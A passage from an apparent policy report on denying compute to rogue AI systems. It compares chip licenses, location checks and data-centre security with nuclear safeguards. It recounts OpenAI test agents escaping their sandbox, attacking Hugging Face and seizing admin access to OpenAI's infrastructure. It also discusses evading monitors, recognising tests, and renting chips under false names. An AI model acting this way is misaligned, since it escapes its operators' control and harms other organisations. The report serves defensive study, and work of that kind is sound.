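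A planner also needs to know who is using a chip and for what. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on these from checks on location. A rogue system that rents a correctly registered server in Malaysia would pass every location check.

### Licenses that run out

An expiring license goes further, because the chip stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which the chip contains many small security blocks, each able to halt an essential circuit. Each block holds an allowance of computation and subtracts from it as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the block checks the signature against a public key written permanently into the chip at the factory. An old license can't be reused, because each renewal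 requires a signature on a new random number.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker must defeat many of these blocks, but they are spread across the chip without a shared protective wall.

Another design puts a separate guarantee processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. The processor monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip.

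The cheapest option uses the H100's existing counters, which record operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined opponent. The counters were meant for debugging, and their firmware interface doesn't protect them from tampering.

If each license covered a week's work, thieves who took 32,000 H100s would get about 8% of the way through a three-month training run before the chips stopped. A rogue system running on 63 stolen H100s would also lose the use of them within a week. But if the authority's servers failed for eight days, every licensed chip in the world would stop. Monthly licenses would make such a failure less dangerous but give thieves four times as much computing.

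A license also controls a chip rather than a customer, so the authority would keep renewing the license for a rented server as long as nobody knew that a rogue system was using it.

### Limits on connections

Designers could also control which chips work together. At start-up, each chip would exchange signed identities with its neighbors and open its fast links only to those on an approved list. It would communicate with any other chip much more slowly. The owner could still use all the chips, but couldn't combine them into one large training cluster.

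Suppose H100s were allowed to connect at high speed only in groups of eight, and the groups could exchange only 1 gigabit per second. In the earlier example of training a 10-billion-weight model, each 20-gigabyte exchange would then take 160 seconds instead of less than a second. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take six months. Methods that share updates less often would reduce the delay but make training somewhat less efficient.

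The same limit hardly affects a finished model. The ten-trillion-weight model would need eight groups, and each would pass on perhaps 50 kilobytes per token. Seven such transfers take about 3 milliseconds. A copy writing 60 tokens per second spends nearly 17 milliseconds on each, so the transfers would slow it to about 50 tokens per second. Connection limits could therefore keep a rogue system from training a successor on scattered chips, but would do almost nothing to stop it from running.

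### Protection against tampering

All these features assume that the owner can't remove them. Engineers can make tampering difficult, make the chip erase its keys when someone opens the package, or make tampering leave visible marks. Ansari argues that the last of these is the right standard for AI chips, comparable to the IAEA's seals, because no hardware can resist every attack.

That standard suits declared data centers, where an inspector will eventually look at the chip. It doesn't help with a smuggled chip, because no inspector will see the broken seal. Unregistered chips need protection that works without inspection, which is harder to build.

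Someone could extract the secret key from a chip in China and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer the landmark's pings in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A world register would be much more demanding, because an error rate of one in 10,000 would misidentify 2,000 of 20 million chips.

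### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to use. The ratings, from most to least ready, are currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring R&D (no working prototype) and speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

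The mechanisms that are ready now mostly monitor chips from the outside. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software that analyzes power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, in clouds whose users weren't hiding anything. Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised work. Electricity meters can reveal heavy computing but can't by themselves distinguish AI from climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

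Counting operations inside the chip is still at the R&D stage. Ansari finds the same pattern across the taxonomy, where the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The tools that are ready have another weakness against a rogue system, because they are designed to detect training. A rogue copy running inference for itself would look much like any other model serving customers.

Nvidia has shipped a monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that it announced in December 2025. According to Wccftech, customers who chose to install it would see which country their own chips were in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

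According to Nvidia, the tool runs a small program on each server that collects data about the chips and sends it to the company. On newer chips, the program also performs attestation, in which the chip signs a record of its firmware and settings and Nvidia checks that record against the expected values. The program can only read data, so it can't stop a chip.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites and that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement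 would begin.

The requirement does show how a chipmaker can influence owners who already have their chips. International Computer Concepts, a seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would promise to install the tool if this helped its customers get approval for more chips. A company that wants more chips has a reason to accept monitoring of the ones it already owns, but a smuggler who never deals with Nvidia has no such reason.

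### Old chips and new silicon

A government's options for controlling chips already in use depend on what the makers built into them. The demonstration of location checks relied on the H100's secret key, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service offers attestation only on the two later generations. That limit seems to come from the service rather than the hardware. The A100 and earlier chips came out before Nvidia introduced this kind of attestation.

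| Function | H100s and later chips already in use | New silicon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and health reports | Software on the server is enough | Not needed |
| Location check | Firmware update and landmarks | Would protect the key better |
| Count of operations | Rough count from existing counters | Needed for a count the owner can't alter |
| Expiring license | Weak version in firmware | Needed against an owner who tampers |
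| Limits on connections | Weak version in firmware | Needed against an owner who tampers |
| Response to physical tampering | Sealed server case | Needed inside the chip's package |

A firmware update works only if the owner installs it. Someone with a stolen H100 can keep the old firmware and stay offline, so the middle column of the table mostly describes control over honest owners. Their cooperation is still useful because each chip they account for leaves investigators with fewer to investigate.

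New chips will outnumber old ones fairly quickly. If every chip sold from now on had a mechanism and the total stock grew by a factor g each year, the share without one after T years would be 1/g^T, ignoring chips that break. The estimates given earlier imply that the stock will grow about 2.6-fold in 2026, and Emberson's figure is 3.3-fold. A more cautious rate of 2.3-fold allows for a slowdown.

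| Yearly growth of the stock | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |

These falling percentages are misleading for a denial plan, because the amount of uncovered compute doesn't fall with them. If coverage began at the end of 2026, a little over 50 million H100-equivalents would be outside it until they broke or their owners retired them. If they lasted six years on average, about 30 million would still be working at the end of 2029, enough for more than 900 fleets of 32,000.

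Better methods would also make those old chips more useful. At the usual threefold gain each year, the 30 million surviving chips could train about 16 times as many models of 2026 quality per year as all 50 million could at the start.

Waiting for chips with built-in limits would also leave much more compute uncovered, because the stock is growing so quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these chips would take 18 months to 4 years. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the uncovered stock would reach about 170 million H100-equivalents in 18 months and 1.4 billion in four years. Growth may well slow before then, but a simple location check that starts next year could still cover far more compute than an excellent built-in lock that starts in 2030. It makes sense to introduce location checks while developing the locks.

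### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill that would require some of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Transformer notes that companies would have had 180 days to comply, which critics called unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

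The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including pings and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits needn't be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with this problem by arriving at short notice.

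Chip companies have opposed the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that representatives from Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has a stake in this claim, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own tool make it believable.

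The bill is one of three chip measures that lawmakers want to include in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The chip bill had not become law as of December 5.

Even if it passes, the act will cover much less than the table above assumes. The committee's text applies only to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. If the United States keeps its estimated 72% share of AI compute and the world's stock grows 2.3-fold a year, about 74% of that stock would still lack a mechanism after three years, compared with 8% if every new chip had one. The text also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which probably rules out licenses that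 need new silicon. Both limits make sense in a law against smuggling to China, but a law against rogue systems would have to cover American data centers too.

### Kill switches and backdoors

In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against building remote shutdown into chips. It wrote that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which would give hackers a way in. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor.

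The statement followed questions from Chinese authorities about the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia feared that foreign customers would lose trust in its products if they suspected the chips contained either a tracker or a switch. In July 2026 Beijing also condemned the plan to put the three measures into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

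Supporters of the act reply that it doesn't require a kill switch and that a location check doesn't need one. A check reveals which chip replied to the landmark and how quickly, but nothing about the owner's data. They are right, although some of them would like to go further later. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from 2024, suggested that regulators might lock or slow down chips in forbidden places once the hardware allowed it. A Chinese buyer who has read this has some reason to suspect that a tracker is a first step toward such controls.

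Nvidia's argument is stronger against real kill switches. An attacker who gained control of a switch meant to stop a rogue system's chips could use it to stop a hospital's. Publishing the design would address the complaint about secrecy but not this danger. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials recover the keys. In 1994 a researcher found a way to use the encryption while blocking officials' access, and the government later abandoned the plan.

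Expiring licenses are somewhat safer than a switch. No single message can stop a licensed chip, so an attacker would have to block renewals until the allowance ran out. Owners with a month's allowance would have time to notice and fix the problem.

China's suspicion is harder to answer, because nobody can examine 80 billion transistors and prove that none of them hides an extra function. It would help if the guarantee processor used a published security core, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which foreign engineers could study. They would still have to confirm that the factory built what the design shows. Any treaty would need to let each side check the other's chips this way, because American officials would be just as suspicious of a security core in a Huawei chip.

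Critics also warn that tracking could push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips, making the controls less effective. That may happen eventually, but Huawei produces 1–2% as much as American companies, so few buyers have an alternative for now.

### An adversary that is good at hacking

Most of these designs were meant to stop smugglers and states. A rogue system would probably be better at hacking than a smuggler, but unlike smugglers and states, it could not physically tamper with the chips itself.

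Mechanisms that run as ordinary software are the least reliable, because whoever controls a server can change what its monitoring program reports or stop it from reporting. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that such a program could withstand a capable system with full control of the machine. A signature made inside the chip is better evidence, because software on the server can't forge it without the key.

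Physical protection looks more useful against a rogue system than against China. Extracting a key from a chip takes a laboratory and a person to work in it. A state has both, while a rogue system would have to hire or deceive someone, which takes time and may attract attention. An ordinary tamper-resistant chip might therefore protect its key from a rogue system even if an intelligence agency could extract it.

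The most attractive target would be the licensing authority. An attacker who stole its signing key could issue unlimited licenses to every chip that relied on that key. Limits on outgoing data, which slow the theft of a 5-terabyte model, wouldn't protect a 32-byte key. The authority would have to keep the key in a device that signs licenses but never releases the key, and require several people to approve anything unusual. It could also give different groups of chips different keys, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

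A newer worry is that advances in mathematics could break the signatures these controls rely on. McGuire's article mentions that on December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Petrie's blocks use a standard type of digital signature, and the factory fixes both the public key and the circuits that check the signature, so neither an intruder nor the manufacturer can change them later. If someone learned to forge that type of signature, every chip with those blocks would accept false licenses for the rest of its life. Designers should probably include a second type of signature from the start, even though it would make each block larger.

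A rogue system might also use the chips without tampering with the mechanisms, by taking over a legitimate customer's account. The chips would be in the right place, with valid licenses and intact seals, and would correctly report this. Only the customer or the data center's staff could notice that someone else was using them.

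## Guard data centers as nuclear sites are guarded against thieves

Nuclear safeguards start with what a state declares, but a thief or a rogue AI system declares nothing. A rogue system also signs no treaties, holds no territory and may not fear any punishment a government can threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction among human adversaries. They would deter rival states by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, but stop terrorists by keeping chips and model weights out of their hands.

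Governments have a set of practices called nuclear security, separate from safeguards, for adversaries they can't deter. Safeguards are meant to catch a state that diverts its own material, while nuclear security is meant to stop anyone else from stealing the material or sabotaging the plant.

### From no rules to a defined threat

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission set no rules for how private companies should protect bomb material, because it expected them to look after anything so valuable. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, describes the results. A photograph in official reports showed 48 kg of highly enriched uranium sitting unguarded on a dolly at an airport. A plant at West Valley, New York, held enough plutonium for many bombs and had one guard during the day and none at night. Records at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, suggested that hundreds of kilograms of highly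 enriched uranium were missing. Bunn thinks the evidence, on balance, points to theft by senior managers on behalf of Israel, but he doubts anyone will ever know for sure.

The 1972 attack on the Munich Olympics showed that a well-armed team could strike inside a rich country. By the end of the 1970s, American regulators required nuclear sites to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that the guards must be able to defeat. It includes the number of attackers, their weapons and whether an employee is helping them. Without it, a manager can't tell whether ten guards are too few or too many. Guards also fight mock attackers to test the site's defenses.

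Bunn thinks every site with bomb material should at least be able to stop a modest group of well-trained outsiders, one well-placed insider, or both working together. Some sites have fallen well short of that. In 2007 two armed teams attacked Pelindaba in South Africa, which stores hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors, shot a worker in the emergency control center and left without meeting the site's guards.

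The largest effort to secure another country's nuclear material began when the Soviet Union collapsed. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in 1991 to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the warheads on their territory. Together with related American programs, it also paid for better fences, vaults, detectors and accounting at Russian sites. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for roughly two dozen bombs. Russia ended most of the cooperation two decades later.

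International law took longer to address nonstate actors. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, writes that they were not on the international nonproliferation agenda before September 2001, even though Aum Shinrikyo had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* then obliged all states, whether or not they had joined any treaty, to account for and physically protect materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also required border controls against trafficking. But it required only "appropriate effective" measures, so each government decides how many guards are enough.

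The main treaty on guarding nuclear material, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, originally dealt mostly with international shipments. According to the IAEA, an amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to material that a country uses, stores or moves within its borders, and it widened the list of crimes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* puts the number of parties at 138. States adopted the amendment in July 2005, but it didn't take effect until May 2016. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls more than 100,000-fold in that time, so a treaty on data center security would have to take effect sooner.

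### How much material there is, and how much thieves have taken

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. That is roughly 115,000 significant quantities. International inspectors cover less than 1% of the uranium and under a third of the plutonium, because most of it belongs to states with nuclear weapons. The security of the rest depends on those states' own guards.

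Governments have had more success reducing the number of places that need guarding. They have converted research reactors to run on low-enriched uranium and shipped the old fuel away. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security* reports that the number of states with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material has fallen from 40 in 2005 to 20.

The IAEA's trafficking database recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14% involved any nuclear material, and that 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which can't produce a nuclear explosion. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts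 730 thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55% of them during transport.

Thefts of material that could fuel a bomb are much rarer. Bunn writes that states confirmed 18 cases of theft or loss between 1993 and 2007. Three were accidental losses, and five of the others involved less than a gram. Counting cases missing from that list, such as three Russian thefts in 1992 and 1993, he puts the total at about 20. Physics Today reports that the last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb. Apart from the disputed case in Apollo, no known theft came close to supplying enough material for one.

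These figures are a minimum. States report to the database voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything in 2025. Police also mostly find thieves who are looking for a buyer, and a thief who already has one would be harder to catch. In 1994, for example, German officers posing as buyers intercepted about 0.4 kg of plutonium at Munich airport, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

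### What insiders did

Bunn and Sagan (2014) find in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody had noticed the material was missing, which also suggests an insider.

The best-documented thief is Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch plant near Moscow. In 1992 inflation was wiping out his salary. He told Frontline, in an interview headed *Yuri Smirnov*, that he would wait for his colleagues to take a smoking break, fill a small vial with uranium powder enriched to 90%, and carry it out in his bag. He stopped after a few months with 1,538 grams in a jar on his balcony. He hoped to earn about $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove.

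Smirnov knew how much he could take because he weighed the uranium and kept the accounts himself. The plant allowed for 3% losses in processing. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, calculates that Smirnov took about 1% in 25 to 30 small thefts, so the accounts never showed anything odd. Police caught him by accident, while arresting his neighbors for stealing batteries. Camp thinks a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with the material, would probably have helped.

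Each of the standard defenses has failed somewhere. Screening would not have stopped Smirnov, who was honest when the plant hired him. A bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, so in 2004 robbers took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average. At one Russian institute, radiation from a neighboring building set off the more sensitive of the vault's two detectors every Thursday, so the staff switched that detector off on Thursdays. Bunn and Sagan point out that every employee knew which day to attempt a theft. They recommend several layers of defense because any single layer may fail.

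### Why no terrorist has used a bomb

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that unless governments changed course, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not. He argued that terrorists wanted a bomb, might well find badly guarded uranium to steal, and could probably build a crude bomb from it. But he thought governments could prevent this by locking up all fissile material as carefully as gold, because terrorists can't make it themselves.

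The political scientist John Mueller thinks this greatly exaggerates the danger. He lists about 20 things a terrorist group would have to do, such as finding corrupt insiders, avoiding police stings, recruiting skilled workers, building the device and delivering it without anyone informing on them. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the group would succeed about one time in a million. If each had a one-in-three chance, it would succeed about one time in 3.5 billion.

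Mueller's multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but a group competent enough to complete the first ten would probably have better than even odds on each remaining step. At 90% per step, the group's overall chance is 12%. The result depends almost entirely on the per-step probability, which nobody can measure.

The absence of an attack since Allison wrote favors Mueller's view. If the risk had been a constant 50% a decade, the chance of no attack in the 22 years to 2026 would have been a little over one in five. That makes Allison's figure look too high but doesn't rule it out. His forecast also assumed that governments would change nothing, and they went on to halve the number of states with weapons-usable material. A model Bunn published in 2006 gave a 29% chance of an attack per decade with plausible inputs. At that rate, the chance of two decades without an attack is about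 50%, so the record so far hardly tests his estimate.

Smirnov's case supports both Allison and Mueller. Smirnov, a poorly paid engineer, took 1.5 kg of bomb material without anyone noticing, as Allison would have feared. But he had no buyer and planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints to companies. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) quotes the IAEA as calling most trafficking "'amateur' or opportunistic". Mueller is probably closer to the truth about how likely an attack was. Allison's remedy still seems worthwhile, since guarding a limited number of vaults is a small expense compared with losing a city.

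Mueller's argument is much less reassuring about a rogue AI system. If the system already has its own weights, it needs only to find chips, get access to them and avoid notice. If each step has an even chance of success, one attempt has a one in eight chance of succeeding, but the system can try again after a failure. Ten independent attempts would have a 74% chance of at least one success. Any AI system that wants to keep running also needs compute, whereas terrorists may lose interest in nuclear weapons.

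### Fewer sites, and a threat to plan for

AI companies have already done some of the consolidation that took governments decades with nuclear material. Nearly half of the world's AI compute is at the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database. Large sites can afford good fences, trained guards and round-the-clock monitoring, so concentrating chips there makes them harder to steal. For the same reason, keeping a dangerous model's weights at only a few of those sites would help protect them.

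Consolidating chips in fewer data centers carries a risk that consolidating uranium mostly does not. Someone who breaks into a vault can take only what they can carry, but a hacker who takes over the software that assigns jobs at a data center could use every chip in it.

The design basis threat transfers better, because the owner has to specify which attackers the guards must be able to stop. A data center's version might include a burglary crew, a state hacking team, a bribed technician, and an AI model on the site's own chips that tries to get more compute than its operator assigned. RAND's security levels, written for developers protecting model weights, already rank the human attackers. AI regulators would have to revise the list with each major model release, whereas nuclear regulators could revise theirs after events such as the Munich attack or September 11, because burglars and terrorists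 don't change much from year to year.

Someone also has to require companies to guard their data centers. The Atomic Energy Commission wrongly assumed that the price of nuclear material would make companies protect it adequately, and AI companies could make the same mistake with compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the 63 H100s that could run a copy of the ten-trillion-weight model cost $1.1 million a year. A large cloud company might write off that loss as ordinary fraud, even if the theft did far more harm to everyone else.

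### Theft that moves nothing

A nuclear thief has to carry the material somewhere, which gives governments more chances to find it. Many ports and border crossings have detectors that trucks drive through. These register gamma rays and neutrons, but harmless cargo such as ceramic tiles and cat litter can also set them off. Plutonium is fairly easy to detect, but highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and a sheet of lead can hide it. The United States also keeps emergency teams that can search a city for a nuclear device and try to disable it. Bunn and Sagan compare searching for material that has left its site to looking for a needle in a haystack.

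Customs officers can check paperwork for signs of smuggled chips, but no detector can pick the chips out. Even a perfect detector wouldn't stop a rogue system, because the system doesn't need to move any chips. It can log in with a stolen password, start a job on idle machines and receive the results as text. The owner loses only computing time, which the police can't recover.

Ordinary criminals already steal computing power. In 2018 the security firm RedLock found that hackers had entered Tesla's cloud account through a control panel with no password and were using it to mine cryptocurrency. They appeared to have kept processor use low to avoid notice. Such thieves often give themselves away by running up the victim's bill. A rogue system that took only spare capacity on machines the victim had already paid for would leave no such clue.

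The closest equivalent to a border detector is a check at the point where someone requests computing time. The operator can verify who the customer is, measure how much computing each job uses and investigate any job that nobody admits to starting. Banks already monitor transactions as well as guard their vaults, because they expect thieves to try to spend customers' money remotely.

Guards against physical theft are still worth having, especially during transport. Physics Today reports that nearly 70% of thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material in the past decade happened during authorized transport. Chips are also easiest to steal before they are installed, so buyers could require escorts, sealed containers and a count on arrival. These measures protect against smugglers and people working for a rogue system, but not against a system that gets in over the network.

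### When the insider is an AI system

Insiders at a nuclear plant are employees, but at an AI company they may also include the model, which runs on the company's chips and increasingly has permission to write code, start jobs and manage other machines. Checking people at the door can't stop a rogue model that is already inside because the company itself put it there. OpenAI's models were running in the company's own test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

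Smirnov's method suggests two rules. An agent that starts jobs shouldn't also keep their records, because Smirnov could hide his thefts in accounts he wrote himself. And the operator should base the allowance for unexplained use on how much would be dangerous, rather than on a percentage that seems small. At the 100,000-chip site described earlier, even 0.1% is enough to run a copy of the ten-trillion-weight model. Camp notes that the IAEA already recommends considering the amount needed for a weapon when setting limits on losses of nuclear material.

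A company could apply the two-person rule by requiring a second AI model to approve anything unusual that the first one does. But two copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever leads the first to misbehave may also lead the second to approve it. Human insiders conspired in about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, yet none of the nuclear experts in a recent survey rated a conspiracy as highly credible. In the same database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. A company should therefore use a different model as the guard, preferably from another developer, and keep a person in charge of the most dangerous permissions.

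Insiders also learn how the defenses work. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. An AI agent with access to the monitoring code could learn which patterns set off an alarm. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially close supervision of anyone who knows the details of the defenses. The simplest way to apply this to an AI agent is to deny it access to those details.

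Alarms are useful only if someone responds. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every one. A company that monitors millions of actions by AI agents could easily have the same problem. If an agent takes a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms a day to find a real one.

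AI insiders are easier to manage than human ones in some respects. A company can read everything an AI model writes for as long as the model is in use, and can give 1,000 copies of it a chance to steal while apparently unwatched. An employer can't do either with an engineer at a nuclear site. The company can also cut off the model's access at once, without a hearing.

These tests depend on secrecy. Before 2004, the contractor guarding Y-12 told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding" and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses. A model that can recognize a test has much the same advantage, so its good behavior during the test reveals little about what it would do with a real opportunity.

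Bunn and Sagan also warn against looking only for malice. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Bunn and Sagan think he mainly wanted to draw attention to the threat he worked on. An AI agent might similarly take extra compute just to finish an assigned task. Monitors that search a model's reasoning for hostile plans would miss this, so the operator should also check for unauthorized use, whatever the motive.

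### The margin for error

A bomb needs a minimum amount of material in one place, which gives nuclear guards some room for mistakes. Smirnov's 1.5 kg was about 6% of a significant quantity. At roughly 60 grams a vial, he would have needed more than 460 vials to steal the full amount. Even if each trip had carried only a 1% risk of discovery, his chance of finishing undetected would have been about 1%. Small thefts are frightening as evidence of bad security, but the stolen material can't make a bomb unless somebody gathers enough of it.

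A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, but a rogue system can use even a single server. Each additional server lets it run more copies of itself or work faster. It can also keep trying after most of its attempts fail. For example, it could open 1,000 cloud accounts under false names and get one server with eight H100s from each account that passes the checks.

| Share of accounts the checks stop | Accounts left | H100s gained | Copies of the ten-trillion-weight model |
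| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 800 | 12 |
| 99% | 10 | 80 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 | None, but a smaller model fits |

Running on servers in different places would only slow the model down. A 99% success rate would be excellent at a nuclear site, where a thief who fails usually goes to jail, but at data centers it would leave the system running.

But losing one server is much less serious than losing a bomb's worth of plutonium, because a few extra chips don't destroy a city. Data center guards can tolerate some failures as long as they find them quickly. If a rogue system gains 80 H100s a day and defenders take 30 days to discover each intrusion, it will hold about 2,400 chips at any time, enough for 38 copies, compared with about 80 chips, enough for one copy, if they take one day.

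## Match controls to the ways a rogue system could get compute

A rogue system could get compute in five main ways. It could stay on its developer's chips, rent chips under a false name, break into other people's machines, find a company or state willing to host it, or buy hardware. A control that blocks one of these may do nothing about the others. Export licenses, for example, hardly affect a system that never leaves its developer's data center.

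### Staying on the developer's chips

A rogue system has the least to do if it stays with its developer, which already has the weights, the chips and the software that runs the model in one place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so the report is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

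A small deployment would be hard to see because one copy needs so few of the developer's chips. Only the developer can do much about this, by making a named person responsible for every job and preventing agents from giving themselves new permissions. A job that nobody admits starting, or an administrator account that nobody requested, would be a sign that these controls had failed.

### What OpenAI's agents reached in July 2026

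The attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but it let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in that service on July 8 to get online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the same service as a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

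Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also took over a program that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it to relay their traffic.

On July 19, agents in separate test runs got into OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some used a publicly known Linux flaw to take full control of the machine they were running on. Others, running on a different model, found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. From there they became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, started a privileged job on it and opened new connections to the internet.

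An agent with that much access could probably have started unauthorized jobs on OpenAI's machines, so the incident is strong evidence that agents can get past the controls on the first route. It is weaker evidence that they can get compute elsewhere. OpenAI's account of the attack doesn't mention any agent copying its own weights or renting chips. The Hugging Face machines may not have been able to run a large model, because they processed datasets, which ordinary processors can do. The agents ran on OpenAI's chips throughout, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12, whereas a system with its own chips could have continued.

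OpenAI was slow to notice. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, nine days after they first ran commands there. By July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. If a developer can overlook a running model for several days while searching, a system that was trying to hide might last much longer.

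### Renting from a cloud under a false identity

Suppose a rogue system wants to rent 1,000 H100s, enough for 15 copies of the ten-trillion-weight model or 125 copies of a model that fits on one server. A month has about 730 hours, so at $2.50 per chip-hour the bill is

1,000 × 730 × $2.50 = $1.8 million a month

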